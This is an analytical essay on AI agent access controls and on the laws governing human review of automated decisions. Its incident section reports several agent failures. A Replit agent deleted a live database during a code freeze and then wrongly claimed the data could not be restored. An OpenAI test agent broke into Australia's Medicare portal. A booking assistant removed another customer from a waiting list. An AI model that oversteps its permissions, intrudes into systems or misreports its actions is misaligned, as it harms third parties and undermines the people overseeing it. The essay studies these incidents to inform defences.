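Salesloft's Drift software powers AI chatbots on company websites. Many customers had used OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they keep records about their own clients. From 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data, according to Google's findings as reported by Krebs on Security (2025). Google said the thefts did not involve any vulnerability in Salesforce itself.

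The attackers took support cases, account details and sales records and were looking for more credentials, such as keys to Amazon's cloud, according to *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team. A Google analyst said the campaign may have affected more than 700 organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. The campaign also reached tokens for other services connected to Drift. According to Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025), Google told customers to treat all of those tokens as compromised.

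The chatbot did not malfunction in any of these accounts. Someone stole credentials that happened to belong to an AI product, and identity controls exist to prevent such thefts. Tying each token to a private key would have made a copied token useless to a thief who lacked the key. Short expiry times would have given limited protection, because the stolen credentials included refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. Narrower permissions would have reduced the losses, since a sales chatbot has no obvious need to export support cases in bulk.

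Salesloft did not revoke the connections between Drift and Salesforce until 20 August, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* reports, two days after the last theft Google had dated. In an alert that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two applications but, according to Krebs on Security, did not mention the stolen tokens. Customers learned of them from Google on 26 August.

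#### The Replit and AWS deletions

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, a period when the live system should not change. Lemkin had told it not to proceed without human approval.

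When asked about this, the agent wrote that it had panicked and run commands without authorization. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce an explanation whenever someone asks for one. The agent also wrote that Lemkin could not restore the data, but he then restored it himself.

The freeze was an instruction, and the agent evidently still had permission to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the deletion "should never be possible". He said Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically to prevent such deletions "categorically". He is right about agents working in development, because an agent without access to live data can't delete it, even if it ignores instructions. But a person or program must still move finished changes into the live system, and needs permission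 to alter it.

The AWS case is more disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, fix a problem without supervision. Kiro's fix was to "delete and re-create the environment", according to the newspaper's account in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The mid-December 2025 interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, one of whom called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and AWS did not require a second engineer to review their changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

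Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. The event affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon called the report of a second outage affecting AWS entirely false.

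Amazon did not dispute that the engineers were using Kiro, and both accounts of the December outage could be true. The misconfigured role explains why an engineer or Kiro could delete the environment, but not why deletion seemed a good way to fix the problem. An experienced engineer with the same role might have tried something less drastic. A correctly configured role would probably have prevented this outage, unless the repair required permission to delete. Amazon also made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, so it evidently wanted more than a corrected role.

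#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent, assigned to research medical spending, tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Canberra), it then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the public health insurance scheme. It took both public and non-public files. The government disclosed the breach in September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

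In emails later tabled in parliament, OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had needed no private account or password, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. Managing every employee's credentials perfectly would not have prevented the breach, because the weakness was in the portal's software.

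NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten credential. The Medicare case partly fits this warning because the agent crossed a boundary without permission, but the public accounts don't establish how tightly OpenAI had limited the agent on its own side.

OpenAI could have restricted the agent to a list of approved websites, but that would have prevented the intrusion only if the list had excluded the portal. The portal is a public source of Medicare statistics, so it would have been an obvious site to include for an agent researching medical spending. The lack of live monitoring was a clearer weakness. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing past activity, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion according to TechRadar's *'This situation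 is obviously unacceptable'*.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches test runs as they happen, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact. He said this let OpenAI notify the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The alarm shortened the delay, but an agent had still gained access. Australia has since said it will require AI companies to report such incidents immediately.

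#### The gym waiting list

In the smallest of the five incidents, and the closest to everyday use, a person asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval, reserving classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarised the case on 11 August, a day after ABC News reported it, and classed it as specification gaming.

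The directorate does not specify what access the assistant had. If it was using its owner's account, the gym's system should not have let it remove another customer. A check on each booking would have stopped that, so this part of the incident looks like an authorization failure on the gym's side, which the assistant's owner could not have prevented by managing passwords better.

Even with a repaired booking system, the assistant could reserve every evening class in the week and cancel all but one at the last minute. Its owner would get the class she wanted, while other customers would miss classes they had hoped to attend. The assistant would have used only its owner's ordinary rights.

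### Does narrow access still limit the damage?

Defenders of identity-first security can accept all of this and reply that access limits only have to keep each failure small, not prevent every one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend reducing the extent of the damage, which engineers call the "blast radius", by isolating risky agents, making systems stop safely when something is uncertain, and keeping a way to roll back changes.

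The reply is strongest for Replit and AWS, where narrower permissions could have prevented the deletions whatever the agents were trying to do. It also holds for Drift, where narrower permissions would have left the thieves less to copy. In the Medicare case, separation between systems may have helped, although limits on accounts did not. The agent reportedly copied aggregate statistics, and the government believes that no personal information was exposed. The breach could have been far worse if the same server had held patient records. The public accounts do not establish whether Services Australia had kept those records separate for this reason.

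For the benefits agent, narrow access means a token that covers one suspension on one case, so an error or an instruction hidden in a letter can't cut off thousands of people in an afternoon. That benefit alone would justify the controls. But the token only limits how many people a bad decision can affect. It doesn't make any single decision more likely to be right, so the woman in hospital still loses her whole payment.

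Other limits would help her more. The agency could delay every suspension by two weeks, which would give her time to call from the hospital. It could also remove the agent's power to suspend payments, but caseworkers would then have to make those decisions, and the agency would save less time than it had hoped.

Five publicised incidents are a poor guide to how common each failure is. They came to light because a database vanished, a service stopped, or somebody investigated an intrusion. A wrongful suspension produces the same log entry as a justified one, so the agency might never count it as an incident unless the person affected appeals or someone reopens the file.

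## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Few existing rules require someone to read a person's file before an automated system stops their payment. EU and UK data protection law restricts significant decisions made without real human involvement. The EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems that people can oversee, and requires organisations that use them to assign someone to do so. In the United States and Australia, the federal government tells its own agencies how to arrange oversight. None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

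### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them, as stopping a benefit does, or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it, which is the basis a benefits agency would normally need.

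In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice read this right as a prohibition. An agency that automates a decision without one of the three grounds therefore breaks the law even if no claimant complains.

If a caseworker really decides on the suspension, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. If the agency has a legal ground for automating the decision, the claimant can ask for a person to review it afterwards, give her side and contest the result. Article 22 spells out those rights only for decisions based on a contract or consent, and leaves the safeguards for legally authorised decisions to the authorising law. The judges in SCHUFA closed most of that gap by saying that such a law must provide at least the same rights. But the claimant has to use these rights herself, and if she is in hospital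 she may not know that her payment has stopped.

Agencies therefore have a reason to put a caseworker's name on every decision, whether or not she works on it. The EU's data protection regulators anticipated this in joint guidelines first adopted in 2017. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result, the regulators still count the decision as solely automated. Dutch courts have since applied Article 22 to how Uber and Ola manage their drivers.

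Suppose caseworker-218 signs 80 suspensions in a four-hour afternoon, which leaves three minutes for each. She may have the authority and competence to refuse, but she can't be considering all the relevant data if some files run to a hundred pages. A colleague with plenty of time would still lack the required authority if he needed his manager's permission to reject the agent's draft.

A third caseworker might read the whole file and have full authority to refuse, but miss the hospital letter because it was under the wrong heading. She would probably still pass the regulators' test, because it concerns whether a person really took part in the decision, and she did despite her mistake.

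### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a bank or similar lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

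The regional data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she sued the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22, since lenders relied heavily on it.

The Court of Justice read Article 22 as setting three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's software produced the score without human help, which met the second condition. For the third, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score with that much influence. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that this last step was the least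 obvious and that it also depended on the Wiesbaden court's finding about lenders.

The judges gave a practical reason for reading "decision" so broadly. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would know how it had calculated the score but would have no duty to explain it under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have that duty but generally wouldn't have the information, so OQ could be left without a useful explanation from either.

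This limits what an organisation can achieve by adding a person at the end of the process. For example, the benefits agency might buy fraud scores from an outside company, and its caseworkers might suspend payments for almost everyone who scores above 90. By the same reasoning, the company may already have made an automated decision when it calculated the score, before a caseworker opened the file, and would need a legal ground for doing so.

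The judges didn't say how heavily someone has to rely on a score to meet the test. Relying on it "in almost all cases" was enough, but a lender that refuses 70% of low scorers can't tell from the ruling whether it meets the test. The test is also hard to apply to accurate systems, because even a careful reviewer would nearly always follow a score that is nearly always right. Since a low override rate proves little either way, an agency that wants to show its caseworkers are deciding needs evidence of what they did with each case.

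### Has Article 22 changed?

Article 22 had not changed by late November 2026, but the EU is negotiating over it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data rules. Its draft of Article 22 replaced the wording about a person's right with a statement that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only on one of the same three grounds.

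EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this turned away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The objection is fair about the wording, which matters because judges have based a prohibition on it. But the word "only" would still rule out automated decisions outside the three grounds. The change to the rule on contracts matters more in practice. The regulators' 2017 guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly, so a lender can't easily claim that it must automate if a less intrusive method would work. Under the Commission's text, a lender could automate a decision needed for a contract even if its staff could have made it.

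Member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have moved the text back towards the original. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22. A later draft dated 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), reworded the article but restored the right "not to be subject to" such decisions. Its explanatory text kept the Commission's point that a company may automate a contract decision that a person could also have made.

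The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. The European Parliament had not settled its own. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that two parliamentary committees produced a joint draft in June, which largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions. Talks can start only once Parliament adopts a position, according to a 24 November bulletin from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The contract change would make little difference to the benefits agency, which relies on a law and has no contract with claimants.

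### What the AI Act makes a system allow

Article 22 governs how an organisation reaches a decision. The EU's 2024 AI Act also governs how a company builds the system. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide whether someone gets or keeps an essential benefit. The benefits agent would almost certainly count as high-risk. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer, so an agency that builds its own agent is both.

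Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the purpose as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards have done what they can. The person assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected results;
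- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The Act qualifies the list with "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that some items matter less for its product. Some items are also easier to deliver than others. An engineer can build a stop button and test it. For the benefits agent, a safe halt might mean finishing or cancelling any half-done suspension, so that no claimant has a payment stopped without a letter explaining why. The requirement to make a caseworker "aware" of automation bias is much vaguer, and a provider could claim to meet it by showing a warning on the screen every morning, even if the warning has no effect.

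Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each output. It might be enough for a supervisor to watch an AI agent that manages benefits and be able to stop it. Even if this satisfies Article 14, Article 22 of the GDPR still treats any payment suspensions the agent makes on its own as solely automated, and the agency needs a law that allows them.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance without their active involvement, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule doesn't apply to checks that someone is who they claim to be, such as when a passport gate compares a traveller with her passport photo.

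The second check is weaker than it sounds. According to the Act's explanatory text, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and recording both checks in the system's logs may be enough. The second officer may simply agree if he can see that the first has confirmed the match. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement where lawmakers consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the areas where a false match can do the most damage.

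### What the organisation using the system must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The regulators' guidelines on Article 22 already mentioned competence and authority, but training and support are new. Support could matter most to caseworker-218, since her main problem is the 80 files. However, the Act doesn't define "support", and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

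The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for using the system and monitor how it performs. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. It must keep the system-generated logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This last duty would help claimants more than most of the others, because people rarely ask for a human review if they don't know that such a system was used.

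Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems, and the assessment must describe how human oversight will work. An auditor can compare that description with practice. If an agency commits in its assessment to reading each file in full, but the median time logged between opening and approval is 40 seconds, the agency will have to explain the difference.

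These duties did not yet apply to high-risk systems in late 2026. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a separate part of its simplification package, which lawmakers adopted on 29 June, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. According to a Romanian news report, Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*, the rules for systems in sensitive areas such as biometrics, education, employment and migration start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and toys start on 2 August 2028. The delay is meant to ensure that technical standards exist before companies have to follow them. Public benefits are in the same part of the Act as employment and migration, so the 2027 date applies to the benefits agent.

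Under the EU AI Act as passed in 2024, high-risk systems already in use when its requirements take effect are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. Until a system has to comply, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main EU-wide protection for someone whose benefits an automated system stops.

### The UK, the United States and Australia

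The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act puts the regulators' idea into statute in vaguer terms, without mentioning authority or competence, though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

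The UK also relaxed the restriction itself, so an organisation can now automate most significant decisions without one of the EU's three grounds, as long as it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The tighter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For the woman in hospital, the suspension might, oddly, fall under the looser rules because the agent missed her letter. If the agent had read it, the agency would have been using health data and would have needed explicit consent or a basis in law with an important public interest behind it.

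In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test these systems before use, write an impact assessment, monitor results and train operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and accountability, and a fail-safe where practicable. People affected should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

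OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for example if following it would seriously obstruct critical work, and must report the waiver to OMB. The memorandum directs agencies and doesn't bind private companies. It replaced a 2024 memorandum from the previous administration, and a later memorandum can replace it without the vote in Congress that changing a statute requires.

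Australia's government standard for agentic AI is the only one of these rules written for agents. It extends an existing technical standard for AI in government and consists mostly of best-practice guidance. Agencies should build agents with defined decision points and approvals, limits on planning, and ways to stop an agent and restore the last safe state. The standard lists "human-on-the-loop" oversight, a form of live monitoring, as one suitable arrangement, so it doesn't always require approval before an agent acts. It also calls for auditable logs of the agent's reasoning.

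| Rule | Who must follow it | What must the reviewer be able to do? | What proof must exist? | In force? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people in the EU | Change the decision after considering all relevant data, according to the regulators | Evidence of compliance; regulators advise recording the human role in an impact assessment | Yes, since 2018; amendment under negotiation |
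| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Technical documents from the provider; logs kept for at least six months | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Public and private organisations | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Evidence of compliance, in no set form | Yes, since February 2026 |
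| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Intervene in a way that suits the use | Impact assessment, test results and written waivers | Issued April 2025; deadline for agencies was April 2026 |
| Australian standard for agentic AI | Australian government agencies | Observe, approve at set points and intervene | Auditable logs of actions and reasoning | Published as guidance, without the force of a statute |

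The proof column is the weakest because most of the required evidence shows that an organisation has planned its oversight or recorded what the machine did. An agency could produce all of it without knowing whether its caseworkers catch wrongful suspensions. To find out, it would have to reopen a sample of approved cases and count the mistakes, or put known errors in the queue and see whether caseworkers catch them. Article 14's requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" might one day lead agencies to do this, if courts or standards bodies interpret it strictly.

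### The moral crumple zone

A rule that requires a human reviewer also creates someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared that person to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator takes the blame, despite having had little control over what the system did, and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

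Elish drew on two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve. The valve was stuck open, and operators who misread the situation reduced the emergency cooling. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Both crews made mistakes, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and gave much less attention to the designs that had made them likely.

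In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers, and found that the driver had been looking at her phone. She had less control over the car than an ordinary driver, and her tedious job encouraged inattention, but she could have watched the road.

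Caseworker-218 is in a similar position when she signs 80 suspensions. She can refuse any one of them, so it is easy to blame her for signing a wrong one. But she can't hire more caseworkers, slow the agent down or change how it summarises files. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm", which creates an illusion of control. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, makes a related criticism of oversight policies in general.

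Claimants would probably be worse off if the law stopped naming individuals. If no one in particular is responsible for the agent, each caseworker can assume that someone else has checked it, and a claimant who phones the agency has nobody to ask for. A named official who will have to answer for wrongful suspensions also has some leverage, and can refuse to launch the agent until caseworkers have time to read the files. Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight includes explicit assignment, training and a place in the organisation's structure. They also expect several people to share the work, including some who look for patterns across many cases and can have the system changed.

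The two positions are compatible if the organisation names the right person. British financial regulation has worked roughly this way since 2016. Banks must assign areas of responsibility to individual senior managers, and a regulator can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area. Under a similar rule, the benefits agency would name the director who sets the caseload and can switch the agent off. Caseworkers would still be responsible if they ignored a letter they had seen, but not if they missed it because they had only three minutes to look.

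### Where liability falls

On paper, the EU rules mostly place the burden on the organisation rather than the reviewer. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data is liable, and its employees normally are not. The woman in hospital could claim compensation from the agency if an unlawful automated suspension caused her to lose her flat. The agency couldn't easily avoid liability by blaming caseworker-218. In a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the Court of Justice held that an organisation cannot escape liability merely by showing that someone acting under its authority caused the damage by ignoring instructions. For companies, fines for breaching Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

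The AI Act places duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. Companies that breach Article 26 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, generally whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and how much to fine public bodies, so a benefits agency might face no fine under either law. The Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to claim for harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a wrongly stopped benefit.

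UK data protection law, like the GDPR, makes the organisation liable. The US memorandum and the Australian standard tell agencies to decide who is accountable, but claimants must still rely on existing appeals and administrative law.

These rules cover what the organisation owes to outsiders. They don't stop the agency from disciplining caseworker-218, or prosecutors and professional bodies from pursuing an individual under other laws. A signed approval record would make either easier, because it proves she approved the suspension of case 4471. The record would be fairer to her if it also showed how long she had to decide, which documents the agent showed her and how many other cases were waiting.

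## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

A caseworker can have all the authority, training and time the law requires and still sign a wrongful suspension. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how well people work with a machine's advice, and the results are mixed. People with advice usually do better than people working alone, but they often do worse than the machine alone. In at least one workplace, though, trained staff noticed wrong scores surprisingly often.

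### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, call errors of omission and errors of commission. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The standard example is a pilot in a highly automated cockpit who waits for a warning instead of scanning the instruments. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Caseworker-218 makes a commission error if she signs the suspension on case 4471 while the hospital letter is in the file, even if she never saw the letter.

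Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that people rely on the machine more when tasks are complex or time is short, and less when they expect to answer for the decision. Caseworker-218 is under both kinds of pressure, since she has three minutes for the file and her name is on the suspension.

People may also become less vigilant when errors are rare. A caseworker who has checked 300 sound recommendations in a row has learned that checking seldom finds an error. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed it far more often when targets were rare. The same may be true of caseworkers, but this is only a reasonable guess because reading a case file is a different task from searching an image. If it is true, a more accurate agent would make its remaining errors harder to catch.

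Anchoring, by contrast, doesn't require trust in the machine. A person who sees a number tends to start from it and adjust too little. Suppose a fraud model gives a claimant 90 out of 100. The caseworker thinks this is too high and settles on 70, believing she has corrected the machine, but she would have said 20 if she had read the file first. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, lists several experiments in which jurors and professional judges showed anchoring, and a study of court records with similar results. It also cites a 1975 study of bail judges who said they weighed many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, so people can defer too much even without a computer.

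Reviewers may also follow advice when it fits what they already believe and question it when it doesn't. A caseworker who thinks young men often cheat might sign a young man's suspension quickly but read a pensioner's file with care, and her overall override rate could still look normal.

People also tend to ignore a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the tool is more accurate than they are. This tendency, called algorithm aversion, is the opposite of automation bias and matters as much, because a reviewer who rejects good advice creates errors that the machine hadn't made.

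### Counting the errors after review

Suppose the benefits agent makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Caseworkers catch 30 of the wrong ones (60%) and miss 20. They also overturn 38 of the 950 correct ones (4%), which adds 38 new errors. After review, 58 decisions are wrong, eight more than if the agency had followed every recommendation.

These caseworkers catch more than half of the errors and leave 96% of the correct recommendations alone, so they aren't obviously careless. But there are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so overriding even 4% of the correct ones adds many mistakes.

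The general formula is short. If the machine makes N recommendations, W of them wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones and overturn a share f of the correct ones, then

errors after review = (1 − c) × W + f × (N − W).

This assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation then makes the right decision. Review reduces the number of errors only if c × W is larger than f × (N − W), that is, if reviewers fix more decisions than they spoil. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

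| Case | Wrong before review | Missed by reviewers | Added by reviewers | Wrong after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 50 | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| Reviewers overturn 2% of correct recommendations | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Reviewers catch 80% of errors | 50 | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Machine makes 100 errors | 100 | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| Machine makes 10 errors | 10 | 4 | 40 | 44 |

If the other numbers stay as in the original example, review reduces errors when caseworkers overturn fewer than about 3.2% of correct recommendations, when they catch more than 76% of wrong ones, or when the agent is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. In this example, halving the mistaken overrides reduces errors more than raising the catch rate from 60% to 80%.

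When the machine makes only 10 errors, review more than quadruples the number of wrong decisions. Even if caseworkers caught all 10, they would introduce about 40 errors of their own. If an agency improves its agent but keeps the same caseworkers and review process, review can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them.

The override rate would not show this. In the original example, caseworkers overturn 68 of 1,000 recommendations, or 6.8%, and 38 of those 68 overrides are mistakes. A manager who saw only the 6.8% might take it as proof that the caseworkers are thinking for themselves.

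Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. If all 1,000 recommendations are to suspend a payment, review saves 30 people from losing money they are entitled to, and 38 others keep receiving money they aren't entitled to. Review is then worth having if one wrongful suspension does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as one payment wrongly continued. Most people would put the ratio far higher, because a claimant whose payment is suspended can lose her flat. But if the recommendations are all to continue payments, the same caseworkers cut off 38 people who should have been paid, and review is much harder to justify. An agency therefore needs to know which kind of error its reviewers make to judge whether review helps.

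### What the pooled experiments found

Researchers usually report overall performance rather than separate rates for errors caught and errors added, but the overall result still shows which was larger. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest study of this kind before 2026, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

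The analysis compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two groups' average performance by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This loss was 0.27 for tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as a caseworker does when she approves or refuses a suspension. For tasks such as writing or making images, people with AI seemed to do better than either alone, by 0.19, though this could have been chance.

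The averages combine opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across tasks. In one task, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, and in another they had to classify pictures of birds.

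| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Bird pictures | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

For every 100 hotel reviews, participants changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but for every 100 birds they corrected 17 more than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one (their 55% accuracy is close to guessing) have little to go on when they disagree with the AI. This hypothesis fits the results. If it is right, an agency that bought a system because it was more accurate than its staff may not be able to rely on those staff to catch its mistakes.

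Still, the meta-analysis is not a case for removing reviewers. Its comparison is strict, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its system is better. The experiments measured only things like accuracy and speed, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that there can be legal, ethical or safety reasons to keep a person involved. Results also varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agency.

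Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. On 26 October 2026, the same researchers released an update in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), which covers only generative systems and shares almost no experiments with the first analysis. It draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results also included the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This interval overlaps heavily with the 2024 one, so the result isn't evidence that the problem has got worse, but it does suggest that more capable AI hasn't eliminated it.

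AI agents did nearly all the work for the update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread designs. They included only peer-reviewed papers. Because peer review takes time, the data probably include few of the newest models. Despite these weaknesses, the update is the best current evidence that the overall pattern in the older experiments still holds.

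### When the advice discriminates

A system can be accurate on average and still treat one group worse, and European regulators hope human overseers will notice. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) presents the results.

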